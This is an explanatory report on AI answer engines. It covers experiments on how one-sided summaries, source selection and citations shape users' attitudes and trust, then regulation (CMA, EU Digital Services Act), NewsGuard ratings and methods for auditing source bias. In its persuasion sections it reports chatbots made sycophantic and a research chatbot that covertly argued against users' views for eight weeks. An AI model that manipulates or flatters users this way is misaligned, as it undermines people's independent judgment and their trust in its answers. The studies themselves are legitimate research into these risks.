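Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A summary of harms changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, by 0.17 standard deviations. For a summary of benefits, the difference was 0.10, which could be chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Even in the middle, a summary moved the average attitude by about 0.3 points. Moving overviews down the page might therefore bring back clicks without removing the overviews' influence.

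People who trusted AI more were generally more affected, though not on every outcome. Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. These findings are weaker than the main ones because people rated their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, and seeing it may have changed their answers. Xu and colleagues didn't report the four topics separately, so it's unclear whether people changed their minds about fluoride as readily as about sweeteners.

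Xu's summaries were also more one-sided than those most people are likely to see, so the experiment is probably close to a worst case. Grossman and colleagues found that Google produced overviews for 93.8% of political queries, and that about a third of its overviews on sensitive subjects took a stance. Even an overview that takes a stance can mention the other side, which Xu's summaries never did.

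People may not notice the influence. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026), which tested AI summaries placed next to user reviews, were skeptical of the summaries and said they preferred the reviews. Yet the summary was more influential than the reviews about twice as often as participants said it was. A survey that asks people whether AI answers sway them will probably underestimate how often this happens.

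### Does it matter which sources the answer draws on?

Xu's summaries differed because the researchers told the model which side to present. An answer engine can produce a one-sided summary without that instruction if most of the documents it retrieves support one side.

Research on this began with search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India. Everyone could open the same web pages about the candidates, but pages favoring one candidate came first for some people and last for others. Epstein and Robertson called the result the search engine manipulation effect and concluded that a biased ranking could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

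That 20% is the increase in the number of people supporting the favored candidate, not a rise of 20 percentage points. If 50 people out of 100 supported her before the search, 60 would support her afterwards. The shifts were largest among Americans choosing between candidates they knew very little about in an Australian election, and smaller among Indian voters deciding how to vote in their own election. The finding held up when Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues tested it again in 2017, with a shift of 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in one of the original experiments.

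People who already have opinions are harder to persuade. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) gave 203 people balanced or biased search results on school uniforms, atheism or intellectual property, and found no systematic change in their opinions. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared web search with AI search and found no significant change in attitudes from either. But people who used AI search were more partisan when they read articles afterwards. Both groups rated their agreement with one article on their own side and one on the other side, and the score for favoring their own side was 1.79 after AI search and 0.80 after web search. Adding references to the AI answers didn't lower the score (1.89).

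The closest test of biased retrieval in an answer engine is *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026). Its topic was ranked-choice voting, in which voters put the candidates in order instead of picking one. The researchers chose this topic because it isn't well known. The AI tool's search returned information either for or against ranked-choice voting, and the tool's tone was either neutral or sycophantic (flattering to the user).

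The retrieved information strongly affected people's attitudes, and the chatbot's sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Both had less effect on people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

Both versions of the information were biased, so the experiment shows how far apart two biased tools can push people, but not how far either one moves them from where a balanced tool would leave them. The experiment also changed the arguments along with the sources, so it can't separate their effects. This hardly weakens the case for concern, because a biased selection in practice also changes both. But it matters for choosing a remedy, since labeling a source will help only if readers care who is making the argument.

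The experiment also contradicts Xu and colleagues on trust. People with more prior trust in AI were less affected by the biased information, while people who tended to see machines as objective were more affected. Questionnaires may not distinguish well between those two attitudes, and for now trust in AI doesn't reliably predict who is vulnerable.

There is also evidence that the sources available to an AI system can change its answers. Stanford APARC describes an experiment from the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election, in which five AI models from three companies advised fictional voter profiles. The models overwhelmingly told profiles with left-leaning positions to support the Japanese Communist Party, and the researchers attributed this to the information the systems could reach. The experiment involved no real voters, so it didn't test whether people would follow the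 advice.

### Do citations make an answer more believable?

Some experiments have kept the text the same and changed only the citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Some people saw the answers without references, and others saw them with references, some of which were valid and some broken or invented.

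People trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them when the answers included references. It made no difference whether the references were valid. The effect of references was larger for people without a college degree.

The effect of references also varied by topic. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, vaccine schedules or three other subjects. Many people have probably made up their minds about gun control, but that doesn't explain the result for vaccine schedules.

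Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a similar result with live answers that had zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

Citations can encourage some scrutiny. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but they still trusted invalid references as much as valid ones. Outside the laboratory, hardly anybody opens the sources, so links will mostly make an answer look better supported. When the AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a fight that hadn't started, the extra sources probably made the mistake more convincing.

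These experiments measured whether people trusted an answer, not whether it changed their minds. Someone can find a paragraph on gun control accurate without changing their view. The experiments also didn't test whether readers care which outlet an answer cites. In a survey of 1,000 people in the UK, published by Press Gazette, people's opinion of the cited media brand decided whether they trusted the answer. But the survey was for a publishers' trade body, which would like AI companies to value its members' brands, and people are poor judges of what influences them. An experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could show everyone the same paragraph about Sean McCann and change only the name of the source, from Reuters to the Kalamazoo Beacon.

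### Do the effects last?

A typical participant in Xu's experiment finished in under five minutes, including the questions. They saw one page, couldn't click on the results and gave their opinions immediately. The ranked-choice voting experiment used a subject few people had thought about. In ordinary life people forget what they read, hear from friends who disagree, and search for things they already have opinions about, all of which should make the effects smaller. But they also use the same answer engine every day, and repetition could make the effects larger. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people in persuasion experiments have often never used the AI system before, so they have had no chance to learn how far to rely on it.

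A much longer experiment came out in November. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

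Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues also ran a side test in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented a favorable view to some and a balanced view to others.

| What people saw | When researchers measured the effect | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided summary on a results page (Xu and colleagues) | Immediately | 0.25 to 0.27 |
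| One openly persuasive conversation on basic income | Immediately | 0.36 |
| Eight weeks of occasional arguments on basic income | At the end | 0.034 |
| Favorable view of social media | First measurement | 0.168 |
| Favorable view of social media | Three weeks later | 0.101 |

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would have moved about 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%.

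The main reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but the share still reached only 60%. Even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The chatbot argued its case only in passing, at most once in a session, so even the people who got the arguments had little exposure to them.

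This is reassuring about a company that wants to slip its opinions into conversations about something else, but less so about source selection, because people who use an answer engine raise the subject themselves. When someone asks about ranked-choice voting, the engine's sources shape the whole answer.

The social media test is a better comparison because everyone had a reason to discuss the subject. Its effect was about half that of the open conversation on basic income, and 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. This is probably the best available guide to how long a slanted answer affects people, though three weeks is a short time and the slant came from the chatbot's instructions, not its sources. It suggests that a biased selection of sources could modestly change opinions about an unfamiliar subject, and that part of the change would outlast the search.

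A modest effect on beliefs can still matter if it reaches enough people. According to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), 13% of eligible UK voters used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In the same paper's trials with 2,858 people, talking to an AI system raised political knowledge as much as searching the web did, so an answer that changes someone's beliefs may well be correcting them.

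### Do balance and warnings help?

When Epstein and Robertson repeated their experiment in 2017, they also tried to suppress the effect. A warning that the ranking was biased cut the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results, so that each candidate got every other place, eliminated it.

Alternating results between the two sides works well for an election with two candidates. For raw milk, giving half the results to its supposed benefits would mislead people about the risk. The answer itself also has to be balanced. In Xu's study, balanced results didn't protect people from a one-sided summary on the same page, and most people who see a summary won't click through to sources on the other side.

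In the experiment on school uniforms and atheism, labelling each result as for, against or neutral led people to click on a wider range of results. Such labels are less useful under an answer than on a page of links, because people seldom open the links under an answer.

Warning people before they talk to a model also reduces its influence somewhat. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general written warning helped people resist a model that was trying to change their views. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT. Telling them beforehand that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.

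But ChatGPT was arguing for the view of most academic economists, against what the researchers considered misconceptions, so the warning made people less likely to accept the correction. A general warning makes people discount good answers along with bad ones, and *First Impressions* suggests that it may do little for people who are influenced even though they are already skeptical. A note next to the Kalamazoo Beacon's name saying that all its stories were about one candidate would give readers a reason to doubt that source without making them doubt the rest of the answer.

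## Who should decide which sources an answer engine shows?

For now, the company that runs the answer engine mostly decides whether the Kalamazoo Beacon appears under an answer. Someone would also have to write any warning note about the Beacon. Governments, professions, rating firms, publishers and users could each take a larger part in these decisions, and some of them gained new powers in 2026.

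### Four jobs a search engine can do

Who decides matters more when the engine does more than match words. In *What makes a good search engine?*, Coghlan, Spina and colleagues (2025) describe four roles a search tool can play, loosely based on human ones. A Customer Servant supplies whatever matches the user's words. A Librarian tries to infer what the user means from clues such as location and earlier searches, and ranks the results by relevance. A Journalist adds context, removes falsehoods and includes a range of views. A Teacher gives the answer it judges best and may criticize other views or refuse to discuss them. Coghlan and colleagues think conversational systems such as Copilot and Gemini come closest to the Teacher.

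Suppose a parent asks whether fluoride in tap water harms children's brains. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that exposure to more than 1.5 milligrams per liter is associated with lower IQ in children. It found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams per liter, the level recommended for American tap water, affects children's IQ. Cities add fluoride to water because it protects teeth.

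| Role | What the parent would get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Servant | Every document with the words "fluoride", "tap water", "children" and "brains", unranked | It misses research that uses "drinking water" and "neurodevelopment" |
| Librarian | A ranked list, perhaps starting with the local water supplier's fluoride level | Alarming pages get more clicks and move up |
| Journalist | The toxicology review, a dentists' group and a critic of fluoridation, with some context | Equal space makes a weak argument look as good as a strong one |
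| Teacher | A direct answer that the IQ findings are about higher levels than most Americans drink | The Teacher is out of date or wrong, and the parent can't tell |

The Customer Servant is the easiest to check, because the parent can see why each document is included. The Teacher is the most useful to someone with only two minutes, but the parent has to rely on whoever set its standard. Teachers with opposite biases would give answers that sound equally sure. One built to treat every doubt about fluoride as misinformation might have dismissed the IQ question before the 2024 review, and one built to discount health agencies might leave out the difference between 0.7 and 1.5 milligrams.

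Coghlan and colleagues argue that no role is best for everything, which seems right. The Journalist suits the fluoride question because the evidence at 0.7 milligrams is unsettled. If someone asks whether drinking bleach cures infections, the Teacher's blunt "no" is better. But choosing between the two roles requires judging how settled the evidence is, which the user usually can't do.

### Would neutrality settle it?

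One possible answer is that it doesn't matter who decides as long as the selection is neutral. Google (2026) takes roughly this position in its response to UK regulators, saying that its systems show "the most relevant, highest-quality results" and give its own products no special treatment.

Every ranking needs a standard, though, and several standards can be called neutral. Suppose the engine finds 20 documents on the fluoride question. Sixteen conclude that the American level is safe and four conclude that it isn't, and the answer has room for five.

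If the engine copies the proportions, it shows four documents from the safe side and one from the critics. If it treats both sides equally, it shows three from one side and two from the other. If it picks the documents closest to the parent's wording, it may well show mostly critics, because they are the ones who write about harm to children's brains. If it draws five at random, it shows four and one on average, but about 28% of parents would see no critic.

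None of these rules depends on who owns a website or how its owner votes, but each favors some sources over others. Copying the proportions favors whoever publishes most, as literary warrant did. Equal treatment favors the smaller side, and matching the wording favors sources that agree with what the user already suspected.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) faced this problem when writing a ranking rule for Google. The rule requires "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), a few businesses asked it to define "objective" more clearly and to tie the criteria to standards that outsiders could verify. It declined because it thought the word's plain meaning was clear enough, but that meaning doesn't settle whether a ratio should be three-to-two or four-to-one.

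But the rest of the rule bars Google from considering whether a publisher advertises with it, has a commercial agreement with it or has exercised a legal right. Google must also apply the same criteria to other companies' content as to its own. These are good exclusions, and an outsider could in principle test whether Google follows them. Neutrality can rule out bad reasons for choosing a source, but somebody still has to decide which criteria to use.

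### The company

The company that runs an answer engine has the best practical claim to decide which sources it shows. It makes that choice an enormous number of times a day, and only it can see what users search for and how spammers respond. It can also act faster than a committee of librarians would. When Google found websites that hijack the browser's back button, it wrote a policy against them and announced it two months before enforcement was due to begin.

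The main danger is that the company may favor its own services, its partners or whatever keeps people on the page. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. Competition would limit such favoritism if dissatisfied users could easily leave, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which requires a finding of substantial and entrenched market power.

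The European Union has also acted under its Digital Markets Act, which bars Google from favoring its own services in search rankings. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a penalty of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a breach running from March 2024. The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews.

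Companies publish mostly general statements about how they select sources. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, models should describe significant views fairly and give more attention to better-supported ones. This standard would help with the fluoride question, but it applies to the answer. OpenAI explains much less about how its search ranks the sources the answer draws on.

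Google offered the CMA two new documents: a public version of its "Fair Wholepage Composition Policy" and an explanation of how AI Overviews and AI Mode present results fairly. It didn't want to disclose the "proxy signals" behind its ranking scores, or anything that would help people manipulate the results. The CMA largely accepted Google's concern about manipulation.

Sites like the Ballot Brief make the worry reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to keep the signals secret than to keep the standards secret. Google could announce that it prefers election sites with named owners without revealing how its software checks for them. If a partisan group then named its owners to rank higher, readers would be better off.

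### The state

Only a government can force a company as large as Google to act against its wishes, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who gave the order. But the Library of Congress changed its heading for a lake within two weeks of a president's order. A government that could choose an answer engine's sources would have much more influence than one that can change a heading, and its interference would be harder to notice.

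It therefore matters a lot whether a law regulates how a company selects sources or which sources it selects. Current rules mostly regulate how companies select them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires about selection | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large search engines, including Google Search and ChatGPT's search | Assess and reduce systemic risks; undergo independent audits | Applies to Google; ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties |
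| UK publisher requirement | Google | Let publishers withhold content from AI answers with no ranking penalty; credit sources clearly | Law; most of it due to take effect on December 3, page-level controls in March 2027 |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Google | Rank by objective, non-discriminatory criteria; give notice of major changes | Law; Google must comply by mid-December |
| UK user choice requirement | Google | Offer people a choice of search services | Proposal only |
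| German Interstate Media Treaty | Large search engines and other "media intermediaries" | Publish the main selection criteria and their weight; don't systematically disadvantage journalism without good reason | In force since 2020; unclear for AI answers |
| US order on federal AI purchases | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Nothing specific about sources; models must be truthful and ideologically neutral | Issued in July 2025 |

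Most recently, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, making it the first AI chatbot to receive that designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search had 159.1 million.

The legal question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine had made a similar case in 2023 (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT was about to gain web access at the time.

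Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks from its service and algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content first among these risks, and the Act's full list also includes harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The Act leaves the first judgment to OpenAI, which is sensible because the alternative is a list of approved sources from Brussels. But "harm to elections" is vague enough that a future Commission could use it to pressure OpenAI, so the Commission should publish its reasons for any demand it makes.

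According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the EU's designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves sources but not the part that writes answers. Huang and colleagues found that an engine can cite a forum thread and use hardly any of it. A regulator who looked only at retrieval would see a varied list of sources and miss that the answer was one-sided.

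Germany's treaty comes closest to requiring search engines to publish their rules, as libraries have long done. Search engines must explain in plain language which criteria decide what they show and how much each one counts. But the treaty covers only services that present other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering of their own. An AI answer arguably does combine it, so a lawyer could argue that the duty doesn't apply to answer engines.

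In the United States, President Trump's order of July 2025 covers only the models that federal agencies buy, though a company may not want to maintain a separate version for the public. The order requires these models to put accuracy first, acknowledge uncertainty, and avoid favoring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This neutrality rule isn't very neutral, because its example names the doctrines of one side. A vendor can meet part of the requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model, which would be useful if the public could read them too.

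### Fifty complaints

The UK's fair ranking rule shows how hard it is to regulate procedure well. Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can act on, and at least 15 business days' notice of a significant change that they can't act on. Both periods compare well with what the Library of Congress allowed for its Gulf of Mexico change, which was less than a day.

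Publishers can also complain that a change has damaged a market. If at least 50 do so within 30 business days, Google has to notify the CMA. Separate brands count as separate publishers even when one company owns them. A newspaper chain with 50 titles could therefore trigger the notification by itself, while a dozen independent papers, which may be all the local press a region has, could not. The CMA can still open an inquiry without 50 complaints, but small publishers would have to get its attention some other way.

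Google also gets up to six months to test a new feature before it has to treat its own services and its rivals' equally in that feature. It wanted this exemption to cover improvements to existing features too. The CMA refused, except where Google applies for approval. The refusal was wise because almost any change can be called an improvement.

### Professions and standards bodies

A profession can publish a standard written by people who don't profit from the answer, which neither a company nor a government can easily do. The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by Reporters Without Borders, is a current example. It sets standards for how news outlets work, such as disclosing their owners and correcting their mistakes, and outside auditors can certify outlets that meet them. It doesn't judge whether a story is true.

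A certificate of this kind would have excluded the Kalamazoo Beacon, since not even NPR could find out who ran it. It would also exclude a retired engineer who writes the only good blog on the town's water supply but has never heard of certification. Professions tend to recognize people who work the way they do, and the professionals who made the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH) likewise imagined readers much like themselves.

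The American Library Association has a policy that applies directly to labels on sources. It distinguishes labels that help readers find things from labels meant to discourage readers. A sticker that marks a book as a mystery is acceptable if the library applies it consistently and without implying approval or disapproval. A warning that a book is unsuitable because of its content or its author's views is prejudicial, and the association opposes such labels because they shape what readers think of a book before they open it.

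### NewsGuard's scores

On May 12, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its reliability scores inside ChatGPT and Gemini, next to the sources they cite. TASS, the Russian state news agency, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension also shows scores for good sources. OpenAI and Google didn't adopt the ratings; the extension adds them on the user's screen, and only for people who pay for it.

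The strongest argument for outside raters is that they can do work readers can't. Hardly anyone will research a website's owner to check one sentence, but a rater can do it once for everybody. NewsGuard's analysts are journalists, and its browser extension links each score to a longer explanation, so readers who disagree with a score can see the reasons for it.

Under the library association's distinction between directional and prejudicial labels, "Owned by the Russian government" is close to directional, at least if the extension discloses other sources' owners as openly. "Proceed with maximum caution" is intentionally prejudicial.

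But the distinction doesn't fully apply here. A library that puts a warning on a book also controls access to the book, and one of its librarians chose to buy it. Nobody at OpenAI chose the TASS article in that way, and the reader has paid NewsGuard for its opinion, much as people subscribe to a magazine for its book reviews. The association's objection would be much stronger if OpenAI turned the scores on for everyone, and stronger still if it used them to remove low-scoring sources before they reached the model, because the reader would then see neither the source nor the label.

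NewsGuard already has its own chatbot, which draws on 12,000 publishers that its analysts consider reliable. The company now selects sources itself and competes with the answer engines whose sources it rates. That gives someone else a reason to evaluate its ratings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

It also gives NewsGuard a reason to emphasize the problem. In its May announcement, NewsGuard said that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news. In August, NPR and two NewsGuard researchers tried 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, and that some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution. The tests used different questions, so they can't be compared directly, but someone who had read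 only the May figure would have expected the chatbots to do much worse.

### Publishers

Publishers can claim a say because the work is theirs. If AI Overviews cut clicks by more than a third, as Agarwal and Sen found, a newspaper may be supplying its work to a service that replaces it.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes a UK rule that now gives publishers a legal right to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers and out of the training of its models. If they do, Google must not lower their ordinary search ranking in the UK, or retaliate by lowering it elsewhere. Google must also report how it avoided getting the same content from other sources. This should help keep out plain copies, but probably not rewritten versions.

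Publishers had less information than they needed to use their right to opt out. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that when Google's control first appeared in June, website owners had to decide whether to use it without data on how many clicks the AI features sent them. The UK rule requires Google to provide detailed figures. Many publishers had wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI so that they could block only the AI crawler, but the CMA settled for opt-out controls. The PPA, a British publishers' association, welcomed the rule but noted that the CMA hadn't adopted some of the association's main recommendations.

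The rule has no complaints process for a publisher whose article Google's AI misreports. The CMA thought such a process would be too burdensome for an index of billions of websites. The publisher can click a thumbs-down icon or withdraw the page, but withdrawing it removes an accurate source and may leave the mistake in place.

Still, a right of refusal only lets a publisher remove its own work from an answer. The publisher can't decide what replaces it, and the replacement may be worse. *Nature* and the BBC have reasons to withhold their work from an AI system, because they depend on readers, subscriptions or license fees. The Kalamazoo Beacon wants to be quoted and has no such reason. Neither do companies that sell the products people ask about. So the easier it is for publishers to withdraw, the more answers will depend on sources funded by someone other than their audience.

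Publishers should be able to keep their work out of answer engines, because forcing a newspaper to supply its competitor would probably leave fewer newspapers. But answer engines should tell users when large publishers are missing, which none of the UK rules requires.

### Users

Only the user knows why they are asking. A parent worried about fluoride and a student writing about the history of the controversy may type the same words, but the student needs the old pamphlets that the parent should ignore. Letting users choose their sources also prevents the system from imposing one view on everybody.

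But users can't easily choose sources they don't know about, and Yang's data suggest they aren't very interested. Those who do care may choose sources that agree with them.

The current proposal in the UK would let people choose an engine. Google would have to offer a choice of search services when someone first uses an Android phone or opens Chrome, and again every year (CMA, 2026). AI assistants such as ChatGPT could be listed if they met technical and security requirements, and every listed service would have to credit its sources fairly. The consultation has closed, and the CMA expects to decide by the end of the year.

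Choosing an engine is a crude way to choose sources. Someone who picked ChatGPT for its low share of AI-written sources would also have got the highest share of partisan sites in NewsGuard's audit. More choice may not change much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that the UK's original proposals did not address the underlying causes of Google's market power.

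### One rule, or a default with alternatives?

Everyone could instead get the same selection of sources under one central rule. Researchers would then have only one system to check, publishers would have only one set of criteria to meet, and rich and poor users would see the same sources. Some facts also don't vary from place to place. Bleach is poisonous everywhere, so no local selection should include sources that recommend drinking it.

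The main objection to a central rule is that it gives anyone who wants to control the answers a single target. Canada could respond quickly to "Lake America" because it already maintained its own list. An alternative built after the pressure starts will probably come too late.

An engine could instead offer a shared default with visible alternatives. It would answer from its ordinary selection, made under a published standard, and a menu beside the answer would offer others, such as research papers only, local sources first, or a list that a library or a medical association maintains. The engine would show which selection was in use. The technology isn't a serious obstacle, because engines already rerank what they retrieve and could often produce a different selection by applying a different reranker to the same index.

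The library record suggests two problems with offering users alternatives to the default. Someone has to maintain them, and a list of good medical sources needs far more upkeep than a local heading. Most people will also never open the menu, so alternatives would do little for the average user directly, and the default would still need a good standard.

Alternative source lists would still help indirectly. If an answer engine gives a different answer about fluoride when it uses a medical association's list instead of the default, a journalist can ask the company why. Without an alternative, people can compare the default only with their own opinions.

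A local rule can also improve the default elsewhere. The UK required an opt-out only for results shown to British users, but *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had made its control available to websites everywhere by September 1. Google presumably found one system simpler to run than two.

Partisan groups would offer lists as well, and some users would choose them. That is a real drawback, but those users can already visit the same websites directly, and a list labeled with the group's name is easier to judge than a website posing as a local newspaper.

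On balance, an answer engine should have a default way of choosing sources, with alternatives available to users, under central rules about how those choices are made. A government can reasonably require every engine to publish its standard for choosing sources, refuse payment for placement and give notice of changes, since none of these rules requires an official to settle disputed questions such as whether fluoride is safe. The company would still run the default, because nobody else can choose sources as quickly.

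Somebody would also have to decide which lists appear in the menu. If the company decides, it can leave out its critics, and if a minister decides, the menu becomes another target for political pressure. The UK's proposal for choice screens is better because it would publish the requirements and admit any service that meets them.

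## How can bias in source selection be audited?

If answer engines have to publish how they choose sources, somebody will have to check whether they do what they say. Libraries offer an example of such a check. Berman proposed 225 changes to LCSH in 1971, and Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, checked them against the list as it stood in July 2003.

| Outcome by 2003 | Proposals | Share |
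|---|---|---|
| Changed much as Berman suggested | 88 | 39% |
| Partly changed | 54 | 24% |
| Unchanged | 80 | 36% |

The counts add up to 222, so they leave out three proposals. Berman estimated that the Library of Congress adopted no more than half of the proposals. That is right for full changes, but full and partial changes together make up 63%.

Knowlton measured how closely the Library had followed Berman's proposals, which isn't quite the same as measuring how much bias remained. The list used "Man" for humanity, and Berman wanted "Woman" to have similar subdivisions. The Library switched to "Human beings" instead. Knowlton counts this as unchanged, although it arguably solves the problem better than Berman's proposal. Berman had also asked the Library either to drop headings like "Jewish criminals" or to add others beside them. It added "Catholic criminals", "Irish American criminals"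 and several more. Knowlton counts this as a change in line with Berman's wishes, although there was still no heading for white criminals.

For his audit, Knowlton needed Berman's book, the current list of headings, and back issues of the Library's bulletin, which dated many of the changes, such as the deletion of "Jewish question" in spring 1984. He didn't need permission, and readers who think he put a heading in the wrong group can look it up. A 2025 follow-up focused less on the headings than on the critics, tracing how their goals had changed over five decades of writing about classification.

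Published decisions also let outsiders compare the reasons given in different cases. Bailund and colleagues found that in 2011 the Library rejected "Butch/femme (Gender identity)" as too narrow for a general list, though the list includes "Photography of albatrosses" and "Church work with cowgirls". The Library approved a similar heading a year later. Because they examined only rejections, their findings can't show whether the Library turned down proposals about marginalized groups more often than others. That would require counting the approvals too, which are public.

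Answer engines have no such list to look up. An auditor has to create one by asking questions and saving the answers.

### Compared with what?

An auditor needs a standard before asking an AI system any questions. Suppose a public library wants to recommend one of two answer engines and asks both whether electric scooters are safe. Its staff have found 100 web pages that could reasonably help answer the question: 60 from companies that sell or rent scooters, 25 from news outlets and 15 from medical researchers. Engine A cites six company pages, three news stories and one medical study. Engine B cites one company page, two news stories and seven medical studies.

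| Standard | What the auditor checks | Which engine does better |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible pool | Whether the mix of sources resembles the 100 pages | A, which cites company pages 60% of the time |
| Expert quality | How many of the sources specialists would recommend | Probably B |
| Range of views | Whether the sources disagree with each other | A, if the companies call scooters safe and the others don't |
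| Users' needs | Whether the sources help with what the person is trying to do | A for someone learning to ride one, B for a city council considering a ban |

The library could truthfully report that A is biased toward companies or that B is biased against them. An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict, so auditors should choose the standard beforehand and state it in the report.

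Each standard suits a different purpose. The eligible pool is the best one for finding out whether the engine adds its own bias, but it favors whoever publishes most, and somebody has to decide which pages are eligible. Expert ratings make more sense for medical questions, because a popular claim can still be wrong. Range of views is useful for disputes about values but bad for questions with a settled answer. Users' needs may matter most, but measuring them takes the most work because the auditor has to ask people what they wanted. Reporting results under two standards would show readers how much the result depends on the choice of standard.

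### Which questions?

The auditor then needs a sample of questions. For their audit of AI-written sources, Allaham and Diakopoulos started with a public collection of 24,069 exchanges between people and AI search systems. They split the conversations into single questions and removed duplicates, questions in other languages and requests for things like poems, which left 11,185. Software grouped these into 76 topics, of which eight, with 1,325 questions, were about politics or health. The researchers then dropped questions that weren't relevant to the United States, such as "Why is Taiwan a country?", and kept 432. The collection had nothing on the environment except questions about the weather, so they found environmental questions elsewhere.

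All these cuts are reasonable, but they mean the audit can't show how the engines choose sources on Taiwan. Splitting up conversations also changes some questions. "What about children?" makes little sense without the message before it, and an engine given that message would have searched for something else.

Writing their own questions saves auditors time but may make the engines look more consistent than they are. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer put each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times for each of two countries, collecting 60,000 answers. The engines gave more consistent answers to the 50 questions the researchers wrote than to the 150 from existing collections. Testing only popular subjects can have a similar effect. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, reports that sources changed more between runs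 for small communities than for large ones.

### Wording, place and language

People ask the same question in different words, places and languages, so the auditor has to vary all three. An English-only audit would have missed that Copilot relied on British and American sources even when people asked in other languages about Taiwan's election.

A user's location is hard to vary in an audit because an engine can learn it in more than one way. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) separates the location a user declares from the location of the user's internet connection. The researchers sent each question to ChatGPT twice for each declared city and twice with no location. The repeats show how much answers vary when the location stays the same. In Busch-Geertsema's test, switching between Germany and the United States made little difference on average, but it noticeably changed the answers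 to about one question in six on at least one engine.

An audit with 100 questions, three wordings, two places, two languages, four engines and ten runs of each combination needs 48,000 answers. Collecting that many is feasible, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected their 60,000 in four days through a commercial service. But there are too many for people to read them all, so software will have to do most of the sorting.

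### Asking again

Cutting the ten runs to one would save money but make changes in the cited sources harder to interpret. If an engine cites a local newspaper on Monday and not on Tuesday, it may have stopped using the newspaper, or it may cite it about half the time and happen not to on Tuesday. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor who asks once a day can't separate random variation from sources that really change every day, however many days the audit lasts. The auditor can separate them by asking at least twice on the same occasion, provided the engine doesn't return a saved answer.

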